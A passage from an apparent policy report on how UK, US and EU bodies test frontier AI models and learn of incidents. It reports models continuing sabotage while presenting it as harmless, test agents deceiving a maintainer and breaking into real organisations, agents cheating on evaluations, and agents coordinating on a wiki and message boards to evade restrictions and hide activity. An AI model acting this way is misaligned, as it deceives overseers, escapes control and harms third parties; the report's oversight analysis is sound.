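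The threat was also more credible in August than in April. In April Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview off the market, so the Act's duties arguably did not apply. By August Fable 5, the general version of the model behind Mythos 5, had been on sale worldwide for a month. Employee-level access to Fable 5 would have given the AI Office something very close to Mythos 5. So in September Anthropic may have agreed to share what the Commission could have demanded anyway.

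But the timing may instead have depended on the US government. Anthropic said at the end of June that it was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to international partners. If it was waiting for American permission, ENISA would have gotten access when Washington allowed it, whatever the Commission threatened. This explanation also fits the absence of Mythos 5.1 better than the legal one does. Fable 5.1 came out on the same day as Mythos 5.1 and shares its underlying model, so if Anthropic had been acting out of fear of the Commission, it would have had some reason to include Mythos 5.1 as well.

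The new powers probably helped somewhat by giving Anthropic a reason to settle the matter amicably, though the public record can't show how much they helped. AISI had no powers and still tested Mythos 5 three months before ENISA did, so expertise and an established relationship mattered more in June.

### Three American bills

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, responded to the Mythos 5.1 story by calling for mandatory independent testing. He wrote that an institute that depends on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth".

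Members of the US Congress have proposed versions of this. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards in its revised form.
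- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

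Of the three, the MONITOR Act would change a tester's position most before a launch. Under a voluntary agreement, the developer picks the launch date and testers do what they can before then. If the developer needs the regulator's approval to launch, it has a strong reason to supply the right version of the model quickly and answer questions about it. But a small regulator with several models waiting could come under heavy pressure to approve them after limited testing. A regulator under the FRONTIER Act could block a dangerous model, but without binding standards it would have less to support its decision if the developer disputed that the model was dangerous.

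The SAFE AI Act resembles the AI Office's idea of embedded evaluation, and would probably give a government the most information about models that companies use only internally. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not begin until the middle of 2028. Anthropic released four Mythos models between April and November 2026, and at that rate it would release about eight more while the new regulator was getting ready.

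All three bills would protect American testers if a developer changed its mind about access, but they would not by themselves protect AISI or ENISA if the US government did. An American regulator with the power to hold back a release might even make foreign access less secure, because putting American tests first would become a legal process rather than a request a company could decline. Allies would need their own provision in the bill, such as a duty to share models with named partner institutes once basic security checks were complete.

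### A British right to test

Britain has considered putting AISI's access into law. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference that a coming AI bill would make developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers. Two years later, neither has happened.

The legislation that Narayan announced in October 2026 was, according to Butcher, a planned amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Companies running critical national infrastructure would face stricter rules on reporting AI-related security breaches. Ministers could then learn more about attacks on power stations or hospitals, but AISI would not gain a right to test anything.

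A British law would also have to say which models it covered. It would most naturally apply to models sold or used in Britain, just as the EU's rules apply to models sold or used in the EU, because access to customers is the main thing a government can withhold from a foreign company. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 only for American organisations, so such a law would not have covered Mythos itself. It could have covered Fable 5.1, the generally available version. A well-drafted law would let AISI demand that version with its safeguards switched off, because testing only the product customers receive would miss most of what made Mythos interesting to a tester.

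The timing rule would matter as much. A right to test models already on sale in Britain would come too late to replace the access AISI had in June. The law would need to make early testing a condition of launch, for example by requiring developers to give AISI a model 20 business days before British customers could use it. Developers might respond by launching in Britain later than elsewhere. That would disadvantage British businesses, and it would not delay attackers if they could already use the model from abroad.

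### Whether compulsion would cost testers their cooperation

The main argument against a legal right to test is that it could ruin what makes voluntary testing useful. In 2025, according to Ticong, Anthropic gave government researchers versions of its systems from several stages of development, configurations it had never made public, data about its filters and internal security information. It changed its defenses in response to what they found.

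A law could fairly easily require access to such versions and configurations, but it is harder to require an engineer to mention that a filter has been behaving oddly, or to spend an afternoon helping testers fix their software. People do these things for colleagues whose work they respect and who are helping them make a better product. If the testers could also block the launch or supply evidence for a fine, the company's lawyers would want to approve every message, and the testers might get only what the law listed.

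The events of June are some evidence against this fear. The export controls were about as coercive as a government can be towards a software company, and Anthropic responded by promising more cooperation. It offered American officials expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, technical staff to work alongside the government's evaluators, and a significant share of computing power for their research. It also said the rules for releasing models should be "codified in strong regulation and applied equally across frontier model developers".

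The company made these promises in a month when it badly needed officials' goodwill, so they may overstate how much a developer would cooperate under a settled testing law. An export ban is also a harsher threat than a duty to submit to tests. Still, the promises suggest that a developer with a lot to lose will often cooperate with a powerful regulator beyond what the law strictly requires, because it wants the regulator to trust it. The European Commission's preference for dialogue relies on the same motive. No developer is publicly known to have cut its cooperation with the AI Office because of the new powers, but those powers are only four months old.

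Voluntary testing can also make testers cautious, because a government institute, like a private evaluator, depends on being invited back. AISI published its August report despite this dependence, and there is no evidence that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute in retaliation. But outsiders could not rule out retaliation in September, because Anthropic did not have to give a reason. A legal duty to provide access could still let a developer pause outside tests after an accident, if it told the regulator why and when the tests would resume.

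## Running the tests and reading the results

Testers with access to a frontier model still have to turn a broad worry, such as whether the model could help someone break into a company, into something they can count. AISI's published tests show how they do this. The counts are often small, and luck can greatly affect the results of ten attempts at a task.

### How a government test is built

A test begins with a question about risk, for example whether a model could take over a company's network without human help. Testers can't let the model attack a real company, so they build a task that stands in for the attack. AISI uses two kinds of task. Narrow tasks each test one skill, such as exploiting a flaw in a website, and the model proves it succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of text. Cyber ranges are simulated networks on which a model has to link many steps into a full attack.

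The testers then decide how much computation the model may use, which can change the result. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute limits each narrow task to 2.5 million tokens when it compares models over time, but allows up to 100 million on a cyber range. GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six longest narrow tasks under the smaller limit, and on all six without that limit.

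Models also behave differently from one attempt to the next, so testers repeat each task, typically five times for a narrow task and ten for a cyber range. They need a baseline to compare the results with, so AISI timed human experts on over a third of its narrow tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. From these times it calculates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in expert working time, that the model completes with a given reliability. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the time horizon at 80% reliability was 16 minutes.

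These comparisons let AISI estimate how fast models are improving. In November 2025 it estimated that the best models' time horizon was doubling every 8 months, but by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, a 16-minute time horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. AISI couldn't say by how much, because Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and no task in the set takes an expert more than 12 hours. METR's results on software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months, so the trend is probably not specific to AISI's tasks.

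A useful measure of safeguards is how much work skilled people need to defeat them. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI's red team, which plays the attacker, took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The team tells companies about the weaknesses it finds, and they try to fix them.

Testers also have to check how a model achieved a success before they count it, because a model that finds the hidden text through a mistake in the test setup hasn't shown that it can hack the target. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

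The last step is to judge what the result means outside the test. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access. But *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that it is unclear how well an ability shown in one setting carries over to another. AISI's ranges also don't penalise actions that would set off an alarm on a real network.

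### Two versions of Mythos Preview

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had two cyber ranges in April. One, The Last Ones, is the 32-step attack that Mythos Preview completed in 3 of 10 attempts. The other, Cooling Tower, focuses on the computer systems that run industrial equipment, and no model had completed it. Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computing parts of Cooling Tower, so AISI pointed out that its failure was weak evidence about whether it could attack industrial systems.

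AISI then received a newer version of the same model, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Anthropic had not announced a new model between the two versions, and AISI warned that its estimates can change noticeably with later versions of the same model. Anyone who reads a test result or a developer's filing therefore needs to know which version it describes.

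Outsiders also used such tests to judge whether Anthropic had exaggerated when it called Mythos Preview too dangerous to release. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports one argument from sceptics, that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. AISI's results support this claim. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview. On AISI's hardest narrow tasks, according to Digital Today, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%. But the same results also confirm that the ability Anthropic described was real and that a second company had it too.

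A gap of three percentage points between two models means little. AISI's figure for Mythos Preview on expert-level tasks had been 73% a few weeks earlier, and small changes to the tasks or setup could explain the difference.

### What ten attempts can show

A model that succeeds in 6 of 10 attempts has an observed success rate of 60%. The testers really want to know the underlying rate, meaning the share of attempts that would succeed if they could run the test thousands of times. A 95% range gives the underlying rates that fit reasonably well with what they saw. One standard way to calculate it is the Wilson method. If p is the observed rate and n the number of attempts, the two ends of the range are

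(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The table applies this to three results from The Last Ones and Cooling Tower and shows how much narrower the ranges would be if the testers saw the same success rates in 100 attempts.

| Successes in 10 attempts | Example | 95% range | Range at the same rate in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Newer Mythos Preview, The Last Ones | 31% to 83% | 50% to 69% |
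| 3 | Newer Mythos Preview, Cooling Tower | 11% to 60% | 22% to 40% |
| 1 | Kimi K3 (a Chinese model), The Last Ones | 2% to 40% | 6% to 17% |

The uncertainty ranges for 3 and 6 successes overlap heavily. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap at least as large as the one AISI saw could still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The newer version is probably better, because it also completed a test range that no earlier model had completed, but these counts are not enough to conclude that it is twice as good.

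The uncertainty matters less if the question is whether a model is dangerous at all, since an attacker can try again. With a 30% chance of success per attempt, ten attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success. Even at 11%, the bottom of the range, the chance is about 69%. This assumes that the attempts are independent and nobody notices the failures, which is more plausible on a badly defended network than on a well-guarded one.

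More attempts would help, and they are affordable at current prices. A full run on a range cost AISI roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so 100 runs would cost about $8,500. Time is probably the tighter limit when a developer gives testers only a week before launch. AISI has released a tool that helps testers use that week better by repeating each test only until the estimate is precise enough.

### A study of sabotage

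AISI has also tried to measure how models tend to behave as research assistants inside an AI company, where a model that quietly sabotaged safety research could make later models more dangerous. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) described an earlier round of this work in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports the results of an expanded round, which tested four Anthropic models, including pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7.

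In the first part, AISI gave the models research tasks in 297 simulated scenarios and left them to work without supervision. The scenarios varied in the purpose and method of the research, and in whether the research threatened the model's own continued operation. Another AI model checked the records for sabotage and flagged a few cases, but human reviewers judged all of them to be grading errors. AISI found no sabotage by any of the four models.

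In the second part, each model took over a task on which earlier work, apparently its own, was already part of an attempt at sabotage. AISI recorded how often the model actively continued it:

- Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time;
- Sonnet 4.6 did so 4% of the time;
- Opus 4.6 did so 3% of the time;
- Opus 4.7 never did.

When the earlier work included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued it, the model's visible output did not match its private reasoning in 65% of cases. It reasoned about sabotage and then presented the work as harmless. For Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, the figure was 5% to 8%. AISI doesn't know what causes the difference.

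A model at work in a company would rarely inherit half-finished sabotage, so the first part is more relevant to ordinary use. It found no sabotage, but the risk could still be above zero. If an event never happens in n independent trials, the highest underlying rate that still fits at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 divided by n. For 297 trials, that is about 1%. If the true rate were 0.5%, the study would still have found no sabotage about 23% of the time, yet a company that gave the model 100,000 research tasks could expect 500 cases.

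Even the 1% bound is optimistic, because calculating it requires assuming that the scenarios are independent and typical of real work. They share a setting and a style, so whatever makes a model behave well in one will probably make it behave well in many others. All four models could also reliably tell the scenarios from real use when AISI asked them to, and AISI couldn't rule out that they behaved better because of this. The study supports the narrow conclusion that unprompted sabotage is uncommon or absent in situations like these.

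### Testing models without permission

Testers don't need an agreement with a developer that publishes its model's weights. They can download the model, run it on their own machines and repeat the test as often as they like. This matters most for Chinese companies, which make most of the leading open models and which Western governments find hardest to reach by other means.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models from American companies. AISI ran 70 narrow tasks, with five attempts at each, to find which earlier closed model each open one matched. On these tasks GLM-5.2 performed like the best closed models from 4 months earlier. On cyber ranges it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost 7 months older. In 2025 AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months, so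 open models seem to be catching up.

The gap gives defenders a rough idea of how long they have before anyone can run a model as capable as today's closed ones without safeguards. AISI warned that the figure may not hold for the big jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. An early sign came in July, when Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, just over three months after Anthropic had announced the first model to do so. Kimi K3 was still some way behind Mythos Preview, averaging 17 steps compared with 22 for Mythos Preview in April.

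That result comes from a joint assessment by AISI and CAISI, which CAISI (2026) published a week after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The assessment also included 41 tasks that required turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 tasks. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying. Moonshot AI had not yet published the weights, and the way it hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run. Testers get full access to an open model only when everyone else can download it too, so this kind of testing gives governments little warning.

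#### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

Much of what CAISI has published about particular models concerns Chinese ones. NIST earlier released CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, which found the model only modestly better than an older DeepSeek model. CAISI's May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro is more revealing because it compares the developer's claims with the government's measurements.

DeepSeek's figures showed DeepSeek V4 Pro performing about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI put it level with GPT-5, 8 months behind the frontier. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% on a public set of science questions, close to Opus 4.6's 91%, but only 44% on CAISI's own private software test, where Opus 4.6 scored 60%. A developer can choose public tests on which its model does well, and answers to public tests can leak into training data. CAISI chose its tests before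 it saw any results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly.

CAISI combined nine tests into one number using a method borrowed from school exams. The method gives each model i a capability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)). CAISI then finds the values that best fit all the results. On its scale, a model with 200 more points has three times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

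AISI's results for the same model show how much such a lag depends on the tasks. It found DeepSeek V4-Pro 5 months behind on narrow cyber tasks. But on The Last Ones, the model did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was 7 months older and had not been the best cyber model of its time. CAISI's figure weights software, science, reasoning, mathematics and cyberattack equally. AISI also found Chinese models behind, though by less on some tasks, which can partly reassure a European official who suspects that an American agency would prefer that result.

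Results on American models are harder to find. In June 2026 Senator Budd, a Republican, asked two White House officials to let CAISI keep publishing, after The Wall Street Journal reported that CAISI had been told to stop releasing findings on frontier models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that open results help researchers and show customers which Chinese models are unsafe. The Kimi K3 assessment came out the following month, so any restriction did not cover every model. But CAISI had finished more than 40 evaluations by May, and allies can read only a small share of them.

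The AI Office could test open models in the same way without using its powers under Article 92. This would give it practice and let it check developers' claims, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's. But no one can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, even if testing or disclosure reveals a problem.

### Staff and money

AISI has roughly 100 employees and £360 million (about $480 million) in government funding, according to The New York Times. The Decoder gives a figure of £100 million, which probably refers only to the institute's initial funding. In October 2026 the British government promised another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Computer Weekly reported in July that the institute would move from the science department to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

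CAISI has far less money than AISI. U.S. House members (2026) noted in a letter on the budget that Congress had given NIST $55 million for AI research and measurement, including $10 million for CAISI. IFP, an American think tank, estimates CAISI's funding for the 2026 financial year at about $15 million, including part of a government loan. Even if AISI's £360 million had to last five years, it would come to around $96 million a year, more than six times IFP's estimate for CAISI.

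IFP estimates that a minimal CAISI, which would run basic evaluations and write basic standards, would need $26 million a year. In July Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed an amendment to raise CAISI's funding to $100 million. FedScoop reported that he withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need, although the committee's senior Democrat supported more money. CAISI makes up part of the shortfall by borrowing experts from other agencies and sharing work with AISI, as it did on Kimi K3.

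The AI Office has more staff than AISI, but only about 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety in June 2026. Most of those 40 had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández, so they could probably run a competent cyber test. Unlike AISI's staff, they also have to read filings and write formal requests, so a long evaluation under Article 92 would take people away from that work unless the Commission hired outside experts.

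Funding alone doesn't give testers everything they need. AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year, and many of them turned down packages worth millions at AI companies. Developers also don't tell AISI's researchers how they train their top models. The AI Office can demand that information but has fewer people who have spent years testing models.

### Agents that acted against real people

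AISI's tests also put outsiders at risk. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents that the institute was testing acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, describes what happened.

The institute was comparing an old cyber range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the task and took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

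In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

The institute's security staff noticed the problem on 28 July, when data began to leave a test machine through a network that hides the source of internet traffic. They stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, halted all related evaluations and disabled internal access to the most capable models. Nobody had been watching the agents live. AISI acknowledged that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and had not reconsidered that decision quickly enough.

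Its own setup partly caused the misbehavior in other ways. Some agents received faulty instructions that made the task look impossible by legitimate means, and nobody had told any of them to leave real people alone. But some misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35. Like the results of the planned tests, these figures need careful reading. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages, accounts and files for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. A single agent may therefore account for much of the total, and the 21% is weak evidence of how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere.

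The incident is also a warning against reading the sabotage study as evidence that such models generally behave well. In April, AISI found no unprompted sabotage in 297 scenarios. In July, a newer model in the same family deceived real people while pursuing a hacking task that nobody had designed as a test of honesty. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models, tasks and conditions all differed.

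The pause also limited what the government could learn, because AISI had to stop the tests most likely to reveal a dangerous ability, those run with safeguards off and realistic tools. AISI has since been building tighter network controls and live monitoring, and it now requires staff to justify internet access in every test. As of its 1 October update, it still had security work to finish. Any testers the Commission appoints under Article 92 will need similar protections before they run the same kind of test.

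By late September AISI was studying the behaviour in simulations instead. It found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on simulated software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Simulations protect outsiders, but they also make the model more likely to detect that its environment isn't real.

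## Learning about incidents after they happen

A pre-release test covers situations that testers chose in advance, and it usually ends around the time the model goes on sale. AISI's tests showed that GPT-5.6 Sol could sustain long attacks on simulated networks, but they couldn't show that it would help break into a real company to steal the answers to a test. OpenAI (2026) admitted that the model had done this in July.

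Tests are also too small to catch rare events. After OpenAI's admission, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cyber test runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which a model had broken into real organisations' systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). An event that rare would have roughly a 1.3% chance of occurring at least once in 297 scenarios, the number used in AISI's sabotage study.

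Testers also have to guess which problems will arise. Government tests focus on dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, but the OpenAI agents that took over a German wiki that spring seem to have been answering ordinary technical questions. After release, customers give a model tools and tasks that testers didn't anticipate, so governments also need reports from the people who see things go wrong.

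### What developers must report to the AI Office

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. The Act defines a serious incident as one that results in a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

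The Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including cases where someone steals a model's weights or the model copies them out itself. It also sets deadlines for a first report, counted from when the company learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved.

| What the model was involved in | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
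| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Because these deadlines are in the Code and not the Act, a company that hasn't signed the Code, such as Meta, only has to report incidents without "undue delay".

The first report covers when the incident happened, who was harmed and how, the chain of events, which model was involved and what the company has done in response. The company can also recommend what the authorities should do. Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days of the resolution. It must analyse the root cause, including any safeguards that failed, and mention related patterns the company has noticed, such as near misses. The Commission published a template for these reports in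 November 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

After receiving an incident report, the AI Office can request information, evaluate the model or demand changes. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026) adds that officials may question company staff. The office could also compare reports from several developers and warn other developers about a shared weakness, which no single company can do.

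AISI and CAISI have no right to any of this. Developers can tell them about an accident, but there is no public sign that either institute received a report on the three cases below. AISI learned first-hand how Mythos 5 could misbehave only because the model misbehaved during the institute's own tests. California's SB 53 requires developers to report some incidents to the state's emergency office, but not to CAISI. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune that the American transparency laws passed so far "wouldn't actually cover these events" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*).

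### Three incidents in 2026

| Incident | Who noticed first | When the developer told the public | When the Commission knew | What the Commission did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, in mid-July | 21 July | Before OpenAI's announcement | Informal talks, then a formal request in October |
| Anthropic models break into three organisations | Anthropic, on 23 and 24 July | 30 July | Before Anthropic's announcement | Informal talks, then a formal request in October |
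| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | A moderator, on 2 June, who took it for spam | 5 September | By 7 September; exact date not public | "Close contact" with OpenAI; no separate formal request is known |

#### Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and data. It detected the intrusion itself, reported it to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI says its security team also noticed unusual activity, but Hugging Face was already containing the attack when the two companies made contact.

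A Commission official told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both privately informed the Commission before their incidents became public (Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). For OpenAI, this presumably means before it named its own models, since Hugging Face had announced the break-in days earlier. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU under the AI Act. The Commission couldn't fine anyone yet, so the companies were at least willing to give it early notice without an immediate threat of fines.

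OpenAI's first public statement was incomplete. A week later, the company added that the models had also used accounts on four other online services during the attack, and a few more accounts in other tests. Such gaps are normal early in a security investigation, which is why the Code asks for regular updates as well as a prompt first report.

A more worrying gap is that the Act probably didn't require OpenAI to report an early warning, because apparently nobody outside the company had been harmed yet. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* summarises a conference talk in which two OpenAI employees said the company had found a message board that its agents had set up inside its own systems to share ways around their restrictions. OpenAI shut the board down, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days, and the break-in at Hugging Face followed. A report on the first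 board would have been the most useful one for a regulator, because there was still time to act on it.

#### Three organisations and Anthropic's models

Anthropic found its three incidents through a search it began two days after OpenAI's announcement. It stopped all cyber tests the day the search began and had identified them all by the next day. The earliest incident dated from April, so neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that ran the test environments, had noticed it for about three months. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed either.

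The incidents caused some harm, but it was limited. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it identified the target as real.

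If these were serious cybersecurity breaches under the Code, Anthropic had until 29 July to report them, counting from the day it had identified all three. The Commission knew about them before Anthropic announced them publicly on 30 July, so Anthropic may have narrowly met the deadline. The Commission hasn't published the date it learned of them.

Anthropic started its search because OpenAI had gone public. A confidential report to the AI Office would not have prompted that search unless the office had quickly warned other developers. The EU's rules provide for detailed reports to one regulator, but in July a public blog post did more to uncover other incidents.

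#### The German wiki

The wiki case reflects worst on the reporting system. Seetharaman and Satter reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a largely dormant site for German-speaking programmers. The agents used the site to swap ways to cheat on tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. Outside researchers found the edits in late August. Reuters published the story on 4 September, and OpenAI confirmed it the next day.

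People familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of it weeks before. The researchers suspect that some staff knew in June, because people linked to OpenAI visited the wiki shortly before the agents abruptly stopped. Willison says activity fell to zero on 22 June, apart from a brief return in early July. If OpenAI knew by then and the Code's five-day deadline applied, the first report was due by 27 June.

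But it isn't clear that any deadline applied. Nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable harm. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, said that their efforts to tamper with the site were attempted hacking, but OpenAI disagreed. If Olejnik is right, the five-day deadline arguably applied, provided that a failed attempt counts as a serious breach. If OpenAI is right, the case may fall outside all four categories, and Hennis (2026) argues in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the company may have had no duty to report.

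OpenAI filed a report anyway. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed this on 7 September but wouldn't say when the report had arrived, according to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*. He said such reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures a company planned to take. The date matters because a report from July would mean that the system had worked and the Commission had kept OpenAI's secret, while a report from 6 September would mean that the Commission had learned about the case from the news like everyone else.

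Two members of the US Congress had less success when they asked OpenAI, after the Hugging Face break-in, whether it knew of any similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, says the company refused to answer. The two had no subpoena, whereas the Commission could by then fine a company for withholding a required report. This is some evidence that compulsion works, although OpenAI may have filed its report only because Reuters was about to expose the case or already had.

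#### The Commission's next questions

According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission demanded a full list of containment breaches from both companies in October and also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The question about monitoring concerns the cause of the delays, since a developer can't report what its monitoring has missed. Because the deadlines only start when a company becomes aware of an incident, one with weak monitoring has fewer reports to file. The Code tries to counter this by expecting signatories to also look for incidents in outside sources, such as press reports and incident databases.

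### Whether the Act covers models under test

All three incidents apparently happened while developers were testing or training models. Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a model is on the market, so the Commission may have no right to reports about some or all of these incidents.

Küsters, who works at the think tank cep, thinks the Hugging Face case probably falls outside the reporting duty. Article 55 binds providers of models on the market. OpenAI was running an internal test, and it says the more capable of the models involved was a research prototype it never meant to release. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, says more firmly that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to testing, and that it would be a stretch to treat an agent as put into service because it escaped (Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026)).

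An unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

The comparison makes sense as policy, since the exemption exists to protect research, not the people whom research might harm. The Act's text supports it less clearly, because it exempts activities based on when they happen, regardless of where their effects are felt. Article 2(8) does withhold the exemption from "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and nobody planned for these agents to attack real companies.

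The Commission has a stronger case for some of the models. European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the break-in, was a released product available in Europe. An exemption for testing before release shouldn't cover tests of a model that is already on sale. OpenAI could reply that it never sold the version it tested, which was less inclined to refuse hacking tasks, or that the unreleased prototype did most of the damage. To judge the second point, the AI Office would need logs showing what each model did.

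In Anthropic's cases, the same reasoning would exempt a run with Opus 4.7 if it took place before the model's launch but not a week after. Runs with the research model would be exempt whenever they took place. The exemption's wording makes the duty depend on a launch date, which is odd because the victim suffers the same harm either way.

Another approach would not rely on the reporting duty. Stanciuc relays Bloomberg's report that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 gives this some support, because it requires providers to assess systemic risks, including those from a model's "development". Under this interpretation, a company with a systemic-risk model on the market would have to answer for how it contains its experiments, even if it had no duty to report each accident. Legal experts questioned this interpretation too. No court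 has ruled on it, and the formal proceedings that the Commission is reportedly preparing would be its first test.

If Scannell is right, the AI Office, like AISI, depends on developers' goodwill to learn about this kind of accident. The gap is also large, because developers run their most dangerous tests before release, often with safeguards off. Küsters contrasts this with aviation, where independent investigators also examine accidents on test flights. He wants the Commission to clarify, through the Code or new guidance, how developers should report serious incidents that occur during testing.

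Even the Commission's broader reading excludes escapes that harm nobody in Europe, and it would not have covered the first message board that OpenAI shut down. A better rule would require developers to report any escape from a test environment, whether or not it harmed anyone. The AI Office would have to read many more reports, most of them about minor failures, but it would learn about problems before they reached companies like Hugging Face.

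### Employees, volunteers and victims

The Commission has set up confidential channels through which employees and users can report suspected violations. The AI Act also extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of it. Insiders are the ideal source when a legal deadline depends on when a company became aware of something, because outsiders rarely know what was said inside the company. There is no public sign that anyone used the channels in these three cases, although successful use might well stay secret.

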